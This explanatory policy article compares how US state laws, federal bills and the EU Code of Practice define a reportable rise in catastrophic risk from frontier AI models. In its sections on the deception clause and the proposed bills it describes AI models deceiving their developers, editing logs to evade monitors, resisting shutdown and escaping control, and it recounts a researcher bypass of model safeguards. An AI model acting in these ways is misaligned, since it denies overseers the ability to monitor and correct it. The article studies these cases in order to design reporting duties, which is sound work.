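# Defining a reportable material increase in catastrophic risk for frontier AI models

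## What a reportable increase in catastrophic risk means

Frontier AI models are among the most capable general-purpose models, and their developers publish assessments of the harm the models could do. Some laws and company policies also require a developer to tell a regulator or the public when a danger turns out to be greater than the developer had judged. Few of them indicate how much greater the danger must be before it has to be reported.

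Suppose a developer put a model on sale three months ago and published an assessment at release that rated the chance of the model helping someone build a biological weapon as "very low". This week the developer's testers ran a longer test, and the model gave far better help than it had before. Nobody has been harmed and, as far as anyone knows, nobody has tried to use the model to build such a weapon. Does the developer have to report the new test result to anyone?

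California's rule on incidents would probably not require a developer to report a worrying test result, because the result is neither actual harm nor a model deceiving its developer. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (reproduced in full in the legislation archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report. Three require actual harm. The other applies when a model deceives its own developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the act does not define.

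A report about a frontier model could concern an incident, a capability finding or a change in estimated risk, and anyone drafting a reporting duty needs to distinguish them. An incident is an event, such as a theft of the model, an attack or a death. A capability finding is a test result, such as the discovery that the model can plan a laboratory procedure it used to get wrong. A change in estimated risk is a revised judgment about how likely or how severe a future harm is. A capability finding often leads to a revised estimate, but not always, because the developer's safeguards may block the new ability completely. An estimate can also change without any new finding about the model.

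A policy paper from Anthropic recommends a separate document for each of these: a system card when a developer releases a model or adds a major capability, a risk report at least every six months, and prompt notice to the government of critical safety incidents. Unless another rule requires earlier disclosure, a change in a developer's risk estimate could go unreported for up to six months. California's legislators also gave more weight to incidents as they amended their bill. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the amendments merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk" and narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm.

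The preference is understandable, because incidents have dates and test results have scores, while a change in estimate is only the difference between two judgments, usually both made by the developer. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's risk report, adds that Anthropic thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low" and changed the label as a precaution. The new label therefore doesn't establish that the risk itself rose, and nobody outside the company can turn the two labels into a ratio. In another assessment,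 Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for" earlier models, so its estimate rose without a change of label. A duty to report every label change would cover the August revision but miss this increase.

The starting estimate may also be wrong. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's February 2026 claim that catastrophic risk from automated research and development was very low. If METR was right, a later rise in the rating might correct the original estimate rather than reflect a change in the model. A duty to report changed estimates also achieves little unless developers must repeat their assessments, because a developer that never reassesses the risk never finds an increase.

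### Likelihood, severity and safeguards

Safety engineers describe a risk by the likelihood and severity of a harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of limits in those terms. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. Limits like these make an increase easy to define. If the estimate for an aircraft part rises from one in a billion to three in a billion, the engineer knows that the probability of failure has tripled and now exceeds the limit.

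Frontier AI developers mostly work with capability thresholds instead. Each threshold describes a level of dangerous ability that calls for a response, such as stronger safeguards, once a model reaches it. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these thresholds are a proxy for risk. They mark the point where a harm becomes possible, but often leave out who would attempt it and what obstacles they would face.

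The developer's safeguards are part of what prevents a catastrophe. They include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, smaller AI systems called classifiers that block such requests, and limits on who gets access. Inherent risk is the risk before safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after them. Suppose a model without safeguards would have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a certain catastrophe, and its safeguards stop nine in ten attempts. The residual risk is then 1 in 10,000. If someone publishes a trick that lets half of all attempts through, the residual risk rises fivefold to 5 in 10,000, while the inherent risk stays the same because the model's capabilities haven't changed.

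Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. If the same attackers would have had a 4 in 10,000 chance of succeeding with other models and tools, this model adds only 1 in 10,000. Whether a duty should count residual or marginal risk is contested, and in this example the residual risk is five times the marginal risk.

Developers get most of their evidence from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do under stated conditions. To connect those capabilities to harm, they need a threat scenario, a step-by-step account of who does what with the model's help. Ziosi and colleagues sketch one in which moderately resourced criminals attack small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The criminals use AI to harvest email addresses, write the malware and compose convincing phishing messages.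 AI reduces the time and expertise they need at each step, so they attack more often and succeed more often. An evaluation can show that a model writes working malware, but not how many such groups exist, how often their attacks fail for other reasons, or what the victims lose. Without those figures, developers can't tell how much a better malware score changes the risk.

### What California counts as catastrophic

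California's legislators put numbers on severity and left likelihood to two adjectives. In their act, catastrophic risk means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer, by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will materially contribute to a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or that destroys or damages property worth more than $1 billion. (A frontier model, for this purpose, is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations.) The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

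- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that the public can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A developer could therefore cite a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not a rival's chatbot. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government. The third is risk from harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A separate provision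 excludes losses in the value of equity from property damage, so a fall in share prices alone cannot meet the billion-dollar threshold.

The definition is narrower than it looks. The second item on the list applies only when human oversight is missing. A criminal who steers a model through a cyberattack step by step supplies that oversight, so the attack may fall outside the definition however much damage it does. Ten thousand separate frauds do not count as a single incident. Because only a material risk counts as a catastrophic risk, "increased catastrophic risk" could mean that a negligible risk has become material or that a material one has grown. The act sets no numerical threshold for either.

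### How risk changes while the model stays the same

A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts and that shape its outputs. The risk from a model depends on much besides its weights, so it can change even when the weights stay the same.

A model's risk depends partly on how customers set it up. A model that passed its tests as a chatbot poses different risks once customers let it run programs, search the web and spend money. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI systems could fail, notes that a deployment may acquire new tools or responsibilities after its first evaluation, which leaves the earlier findings incomplete. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) tells developers to re-test the affected components after any material change in tool use, agent capabilities or release method.

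The computing power used per answer also affects test scores. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks covering software engineering, mathematics, medicine, cybersecurity and general expert knowledge. It allowed far more tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) than published tests usually do. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, models had 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the typical limit, and could submit answers repeatedly. Scores rose substantially on several benchmarks, including cybersecurity, and newer models reached higher scores at the large budgets. A low score at release may therefore reflect a limited testing budget. As computing gets cheaper, more users can afford the larger budget, and the old score becomes a less accurate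 measure of what the model can do for them. In the cyber tests, however, the model learned whether each attempt had succeeded, which a real attacker would only sometimes know.

Safeguards can fail without any change to the underlying model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two products built on the same model: Claude Fable 5, for general use, with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer, for a small group of trusted partners. Three days later the US government placed export controls on both, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, in one case with code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor, because less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the same demonstration, and reports that a new classifier blocks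 the technique in over 99% of cases. This is the company's own account, and it had a great deal at stake in the dispute. Still, the government responded to the bypass with an order that took effect immediately, while Anthropic considered it routine defensive work. Anthropic says the industry has no consensus on how to describe the severity of a bypass objectively.

Risk can also rise because more people use a model. If one person in ten million would attempt a particular attack, a product with a million users probably has no such person among them, but a product with a billion users should have about a hundred. Developers hold the figures that would show such growth, but Ziosi and colleagues find that they disclose little. A developer that has published its weights has even less control, since others can fine-tune their copies and weaken the safety training. *The California Report on Frontier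 AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor had requested, argued for reporting adverse events after release partly because harms that arise in practice matter more as adoption widens, and no safety policy prevents all of them.

Sometimes only the developer's knowledge of the risk changes. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran all the traffic from its human-feedback contractors without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests, a lapse covered in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* explains that the setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the log of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. It disclosed the lapse in August, after the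 classifiers were back on, so the estimate of past risk rose after the present risk had fallen. A duty to report increases in risk could miss this case, but a duty to report that the last assessment was too low would catch it.

Developers do not always have a process for handling such discoveries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Google DeepMind had committed to updating its risk domains at least once a year but had no formal mechanism for adding risks discovered after release to its risk models.

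### The five parts of a definition

The developer in the opening case cannot work out what it owes anyone until the duty settles five matters.

1. The baseline is the earlier level of risk that the developer compares with the new one. It might be the assessment published at release, the latest internal estimate, or the world without the model.
2. The measure is the quantity under comparison, such as the yearly chance of an event that kills more than 50 people. The duty has to specify whether this counts safeguards and whether it subtracts what other tools would have made possible.
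3. The size is how far the measure must rise. A doubling from one in a billion and a doubling from one in a hundred are the same ratio and very different news.
4. The certainty is how sure the developer must be. One surprising test run might be a fluke, but a developer that waits for proof may report after the harm.
5. The deadline and the recipient settle when the report is due and who gets it.

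Baseline, measure, size and certainty make up the trigger, the fact or finding that starts the duty to report. Legislators find the deadline and recipient easier to specify. California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. It is clear enough when somebody discovers a theft or a death, but much less clear when somebody discovers that an estimate has changed. The reporting period could start when the test finishes, when an analyst revises the figure, or when management accepts the revision, and inside a large company those dates may be weeks apart.

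## Reporting triggers in United States laws and bills

California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of a critical safety incident, so a developer with a worrying result must first decide whether it has one. The California act, better known by its bill number, SB 53, recognises only these events:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that leads to death or bodily injury;
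- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- a loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- deception by a frontier model that is aimed at its developer's controls or monitoring and meets two further conditions.

Under this wording, the theft of even the most dangerous model's weights is not a reportable incident until someone is hurt. The act's whistleblower chapter has a wider definition, which also covers thefts of weights that lead only to loss of property. But that definition helps decide which employees the chapter protects, and it doesn't extend the developer's duty to report. On a strict reading, the clause on materialised risk requires a report even later, only after the catastrophe has happened.

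The 24-hour deadline for imminent risks doesn't fill the gap, because it applies only after a critical safety incident. A developer with strong grounds to expect an attack would have no duty under this provision to notify anyone, although other laws might require it to. The legislators seem to have hoped for broader reporting. Their findings describe incident reporting as a way for the government to respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" in a frontier model, but a new capability is not on the list of reportable incidents.

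### What the deception clause requires

Because only the deception clause works before anyone suffers harm, its wording matters a great deal.

The model must use deceptive techniques against its own developer, so misleading a customer or an outside evaluator doesn't count, even if the same behaviour would alarm the developer. The deception must also serve to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A model that invents a citation in a memo to its developer doesn't meet this second condition, because it hasn't interfered with any control.

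The behaviour must also occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Developers run tests designed to elicit deception, for instance by giving a model a goal and a monitor that stands in the way. Deception in such a test is not reportable. This is reasonable, because otherwise the developers who test hardest would file the most reports, but it excludes tests that can produce some of the clearest evidence about deception. The clause can still apply if a model tampers with its monitor during an ordinary coding test, because that test was not designed to elicit deception.

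Finally, the deception must occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The act's definition of catastrophic risk already contains "material" and "materially", so a developer applying the clause must look for a material increase in a material risk of a material contribution, and the act doesn't define any of the three.

Suppose a model doing engineering work inside the company skips some tests and edits a log so that the monitoring program doesn't notice. The developer had assumed that its monitor would miss 5% of such tampering, but finds that it missed half. If the developer's estimate of the risk from losing control of the model is proportional to that miss rate, it rises from 1 in 1,000,000 per year to 1 in 100,000. One lawyer files a report because the risk has increased tenfold, while another looks at the absolute change, nine in a million, and doesn't.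 A third points out that the monitor was always this bad, so the risk was 1 in 100,000 all along and only the developer's knowledge has changed. The statute doesn't clearly rule out any of these readings.

"Demonstrates" is also hard to apply. A strict reading requires the conduct itself to prove that the risk is higher, so a log with some unexplained gaps would not be enough. A looser reading treats any successful deception of a monitor as proof, because it weakens every safety argument that relied on the monitor. The looser reading gives the words "materially increased" almost no effect, which gives a court a reason to reject it.

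The developer first decides whether it must report, and the state's Attorney General may challenge that decision. Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. Two features of the act favour reporting in doubtful cases. First, the act must be construed liberally to carry out its purposes. Second, a developer that makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk is not liable if it acted reasonably and in good faith, but the act has no such exception for a developer that reasonably concluded it had nothing to report. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under this section if they fail to do so.

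Experience may not quickly settle what counts as material. Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will give the legislature and the governor only anonymised, aggregated information about them, in annual reports from January 2027, so a developer can't look up what a rival treated as material. The act requires an incident report to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, but not an estimate of risk.

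Outsiders will also struggle to notice when a developer fails to file a required report. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The objection is strongest for the deception clause, because an edited log, unlike a death, usually leaves no evidence outside the company.

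The act does little to help state agencies define "materially increased". The only regulations it expressly lets the Office of Emergency Services adopt are ones that accept a federal reporting rule in place of California's. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the act's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only for "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", so its review need not cover "materially increased".

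### Where else a higher risk might surface in California

A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates in writing. An official who compares successive summaries might notice that an estimate has risen, but the developer doesn't have to point out the increase, and a longer schedule delays the comparison. The summaries also don't cover what customers might do with the model.

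A separate duty covers customers' use. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, so each such release should come with a new assessment that readers can compare with the old one. The act lets each large developer decide what counts as "substantially modified", but requires it to describe in its published safety framework how it decides. Two companies could therefore make the same change, such as letting a model work unattended for twice as long, and only one might have to publish a report.

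The developer in the opening case has a worrying biology result but has not modified its model, so it owes no new transparency report. The internal-use summaries don't cover what its customers might do. It can apparently leave its "very low" rating on its website. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the company would be unwise to repeat the rating in a new document. It is unclear from the law's text whether leaving the old document online counts as making the statement again.

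A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But the public may have to wait until the developer's next release to learn that the risk itself has changed.

SB 53 protects employees who report some risks that the company itself does not have to report. The protection covers employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents who go to the Attorney General or a federal authority. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, but no incident needs to have occurred. A worried tester could therefore take the biology result to the Attorney General even though the company had no duty to report it to the state. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel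 for such concerns and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director whom the employee accuses.

### New York and Illinois: the same incidents, a shorter deadline

New York and Illinois used California's list of incidents almost word for word. The amended version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed an earlier version on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, according to a law-firm alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended version includes the deception clause with the same undefined phrase. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, but keeps the 24-hour deadline for imminent risks of death or serious physical injury.

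The starting point of New York's 72-hour deadline may matter more than its shorter length. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. In California, a developer might argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until an internal review concluded that one had occurred, whereas in New York the facts can start the clock while the review is still under way. This is a clear improvement for incidents involving death or injury, but it is harder to apply to deception because the legislators left a phrase in that trigger undefined.

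New York's act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and authorises it to adopt implementing rules and consider additional reporting requirements where they would help safety and transparency. The office could probably define "materially increased" by regulation, and it might also require developers to report a raised estimate of risk. A New York definition wouldn't bind California, but a company that had built its procedures around that definition would have little reason to maintain a different test for the same words in California.

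A large developer also needs the office's agreement to submit internal-use summaries on a schedule other than every three months, whereas in California it only has to give notice. Penalties are higher too, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, as the Springfield Business Journal reported. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), counts it as the third state law built on the same template, with definitions that closely track the other two. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets a deadline of 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief, and requires the report to go to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

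Illinois adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028 for large developers. The audit only partly addresses the complaint that nobody checks compliance in California. In the engrossed text, it covers the section on safety frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, but the duty to report incidents is in a different section. The auditor can look at how the company identifies incidents, because the framework must describe that, but doesn't have to review each case in which the company decided that a deception was immaterial.

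Neither state changes the outcome for the developer with the biology result, because a shorter deadline doesn't matter when the finding isn't on the list.

### The FRONTIER Act: incidents without harm, and findings that expire

A federal bill in the US House of Representatives would require reports of more events. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, announced the bill on 23 July 2026 with six sponsors from both parties. The House referred it the same day to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no later step as of 9 September.

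The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the same four incidents as California's law, but it drops the injury requirement for two of them. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control are reportable whether or not anyone gets hurt. A developer must report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovery. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the four triggers require no harm and that an earlier draft allowed 15 days.

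Because the FRONTIER Act drops the harm requirement, its reporting duty depends heavily on the meaning of "loss of control", which the bill does not define. A coding agent that deletes a folder it was told to leave alone is out of control in some sense. That question rarely matters under the state laws, because a deleted folder would not meet their harm requirement. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer might have to report it, and a regulator could receive thousands of such reports. The deception clause still requires "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the bill also leaves undefined. Oddly, a model that openly escapes its controls would therefore always create a reportable incident, while one that escapes by deceiving its developer might not, unless the developer also treats the deception as a loss of control.

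The bill handles changes to a model better than SB 53 does. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a risk assessment necessary. Its examples are a new fine-tuning option, the release of weights and a new feature. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write criteria, so companies wouldn't each choose their own. The definition doesn't cover cases where the developer changes nothing, such as when a bypass spreads among users or a test reveals an ability the model already had.

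For those cases the bill relies on outside verifiers. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, must retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier assesses the developer at least every six months. Between assessments it must file a supplemental report within seven days of determining, in light of new information, new capabilities or material changes to a model, that:

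- its earlier finding of acceptable risk mitigation is no longer valid;
- the corrections it recommended would no longer be adequate; or
- a statement the developer made in response to an earlier assessment is no longer accurate or is materially misleading.

Of the US texts, this comes closest to a duty to report an increase in risk. The baseline is the verifier's last report, and the duty applies once that report is no longer true, even if nobody has been harmed and the model hasn't changed. The Under Secretary and the developer receive the supplemental report at the same time, so the developer can't hold it back.

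Unusually, the bill makes the size of a reportable increase depend on the model's benefits. Mitigation is acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. Suppose a verifier puts a model's benefits at $50 billion a year and the expected harm from catastrophes (probability times severity) at $1 billion. If the expected harm rises tenfold to $10 billion, the benefits still outweigh it and the earlier finding remains valid. For a model with benefits of $1.2 billion and the same initial expected harm, a rise of just over 20% would require a report. The risk of the most useful models can therefore grow the most without a report, and these models are likely to have the most users.

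The provision on inaccurate statements could cover some of these increases, but only if the developer described the risk specifically. If a company put a risk at 1 in 10,000 and it rises to 1 in 1,000, the company's statement is inaccurate. A description of the risk as "low" might still be accurate after the same increase, so a well-advised developer will prefer vague wording.

Verifiers have a strong reason to file, because the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified turn out not to meet the standard. To keep its licence, the verifier must show that it identified the failure and recommended adequate corrections, and that the developer failed to carry them out. The bigger difficulty is learning of a new result. The bill gives the verifier timely access to records and staff "upon request", but doesn't clearly require the developer to volunteer a surprising test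 result. A verifier that doesn't know about the biology test may not ask for the result until its next assessment.

The bill has a more urgent procedure if a verifier determines that a model falls short of acceptable mitigation in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as one that is present or impending. The verifier must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who may suspend or restrict the model. Anthropic's draft bill would similarly require independent evaluators to report an "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours. These duties are useful in an emergency, but they wouldn't cover a slow rise in the chance of catastrophe from very low to low.

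If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, it could end the state experiments. The bill's pre-emption clause would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in several areas, including incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. New York might then lose the chance to set a definition of "materially increased" that everyone else would use. A frontier developer below the "very large" tier would have no verifier, so a change in the risk from its customers' use could go unreported until its next release.

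### A bill that makes the capability itself reportable

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill from Rep. Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas), would instead require a developer to report certain capabilities to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a model has them. The House referred the bill to the Committee on Energy and Commerce on 25 June 2026. It was still there on 20 July, with no amendments, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

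The reportable capabilities include those that could materially enable or accelerate the development of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons by giving uplift to people who would otherwise lack the ability. They also include serious offensive cyber capabilities, and an unprompted ability to speed up or automate AI research where the developer sees serious implications for security or public safety. The developer with the surprising biology test probably does have to report here. It doesn't need to wait for an attack or estimate how many would-be attackers exist.

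The bill still contains vague terms, since a capability must "materially" enable weapons work and, depending on its scale, speed or sophistication, may also have to pose "serious risks". But a biologist can judge whether a model materially helps with a laboratory task much more easily than anyone can judge whether the yearly chance of a catastrophe has materially increased. The bill also directs the Secretary to describe the reportable categories clearly, minimise unnecessary ambiguity, and decide by regulation which models and developers the bill covers.

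The trigger's weakness is that it is based on a level of capability rather than an increase. Suppose a developer reports at release that its model can materially help with biological weapons, and six months later finds that the help is five times as effective. The model had already met the trigger at release. The bill requires supplemental reports as "additional material information" becomes available, which would probably cover the new result. But it does not specify how much better the model has to get before the information counts as material, so the problem of defining a material increase remains for models that are already dangerous.

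The bill covers deception much more broadly than SB 53. It applies to behaviour that expresses an attempt to evade oversight, deceive evaluators or operators, resist shutdown or get round safeguards, whether or not catastrophic risk has increased. Its exclusion for tests is also narrower, because behaviour that appears only because a test was designed to produce it is exempt only if the model is not in production and the behaviour doesn't indicate what the model would do in deployment. A developer whose designed test reveals a realistic tendency to deceive would have to report it under this bill but not under SB 53.

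Moran's bill also covers near misses, which SB 53 leaves out. The developer must report a situation in which one of the listed incidents or harms was reasonably likely, would have posed a serious risk, and failed to happen only for reasons unrelated to the developer's safeguards. For example, the developer must report a case in which a user obtains working instructions for a weapon but gives up for lack of skill. This provision doesn't apply if a classifier blocks the instructions. The distinction is sensible, because the developer can't rely on luck to stop the next attempt. It can be hard to apply when a safeguard and luck both played a part, since "only" exempts the developer if the safeguard contributed at all.

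This bill would bar anyone from using a report as evidence against the developer in a civil or criminal case, and would bar governments from using the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. Governments could still use the information to respond to the danger and to enforce the reporting duty itself, with penalties of up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation. These protections should encourage early and uncertain reports, but a regulator who learned of a serious problem from the developer might have to establish the facts again from other evidence before acting against it.

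### The triggers compared

| Text | Trigger | Must harm have occurred? | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, incidents | One of four critical safety incidents | Yes, except for deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority |
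| California SB 53, internal use | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use | No | Every three months or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services |
| California SB 53, transparency report | Deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | No | Before or at deployment | The public |
| New York RAISE Act, incidents | The same four incidents | Yes, except for deception | 72 hours from determination or from facts supporting a reasonable belief; 24 hours if imminent | Office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority |
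| Illinois SB 315 (engrossed text), incidents | The same four incidents | Yes, except for deception | 72 hours from facts supporting a reasonable belief; 24 hours if imminent | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), incidents | Unauthorised access to weights, loss of control, materialised catastrophic risk, or deception that shows materially increased risk | Only for materialised risk | 72 hours from facts supporting a reasonable belief; 24 hours if imminent | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; law enforcement if imminent |
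| FRONTIER Act (bill), supplemental report | Verifier determines that an earlier finding, recommendation or developer statement no longer holds | No | Seven days from determination | Under Secretary and the developer |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), emergency referral | Verifier determines that inadequate mitigation poses an imminent catastrophic risk | No | 72 hours from determination | Secretary of Commerce |
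| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Listed dangerous capabilities, evasive behaviour, theft or credible attempted theft of weights, or near misses | No | Seven days from knowledge or reasonable belief; sooner if the risk is imminent or ongoing | Secretary of Commerce |

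## The European Union's duty to update a model's safety report

In the European Union, the developer with the surprising biology result would probably have to report it. The developer would have to check whether its original argument for releasing the model still holds, but nobody would need to show that the chance of an attack had risen by a given amount.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 3 defines this as risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale. Unlike California's definition, the EU's sets no minimum number of deaths or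 amount of damage.

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, according to a statement by its lead drafters on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website, and doesn't prove that a developer complies with the act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

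### The argument a developer files before release

Before a signatory puts a model on the EU market, it must write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the act's rules for general-purpose models. The report must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The signatory therefore helps define what triggers an update. It might write that its justification no longer holds if a tester with no biology training completes a certain laboratory procedure with the model's help.

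The developer also decides in advance what "acceptable" means. For each of the four risks, it defines risk tiers, mainly by what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. In biology, the lowest tier might be explaining textbook methods, the next correcting a trained scientist's mistakes, and the highest guiding a beginner through the whole process. The developer sets out which safeguards each tier would require and estimates when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

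A developer has to leave a safety margin below a tier. The margin must allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and safeguards that users get around. The Code also mentions the accuracy of similar assessments in the past, so a company whose recent estimates proved too low should leave a larger margin. But the Code only requires the margin to be "appropriate", so one company might leave a whole tier and another a few points on a test.

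Signatories have to estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but the estimate can be a word such as "moderate". Their duty to update the report doesn't depend on a change in that estimate.

### What undermines the justification

A signatory must update its Model Report when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification "has been materially undermined". The European Commission's text gives five examples of such grounds:

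- one of the conditions that the developer listed in advance has come about;
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or access to resources have changed materially or will do so, for example through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer;
- people's use of the model, or the way they build it into other systems, has changed materially or will do so;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
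- new developments materially weaken the link between the evaluations and real use, materially improve evaluation methods, or otherwise suggest that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate.

The last example covers the developer in the opening case, even though that developer hasn't changed its model. If the developer rated the risk "very low" because the model had failed a short test, and the model passes a longer one, the assessment looks materially inaccurate, provided the longer test fairly measures what people could do with the model.

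The example about near misses is very broad. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, which seems to include cases where the developer's safeguard worked. A "similar model" can also belong to another company, so a model's escape from one developer's test environment could oblige rivals to reopen their reports. Read literally, the example would require a large developer to update its report constantly, since filters presumably block some dangerous requests every day. It makes more sense to treat the examples as situations in which justifications often fail, and still check whether the event undermines the particular justification in the report. The Code doesn't say which reading is right, and its glossary doesn't define "material".

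The list for Model Reports doesn't mention safeguards that stop working, but a rule about the developer's framework, its general document on managing risk, does. A signatory must review the framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined it, such as a material change in a model's risk because its safeguards have become less effective. This is the closest the Code comes to a duty based on a change in risk itself, but it only requires the signatory to review its procedures, and the AI Office automatically receives only an updated framework. A safeguard bypass that spreads among users would require an update to the Model Report only if it counted as a sign that the assessment is inaccurate or matched a condition on the developer's list.

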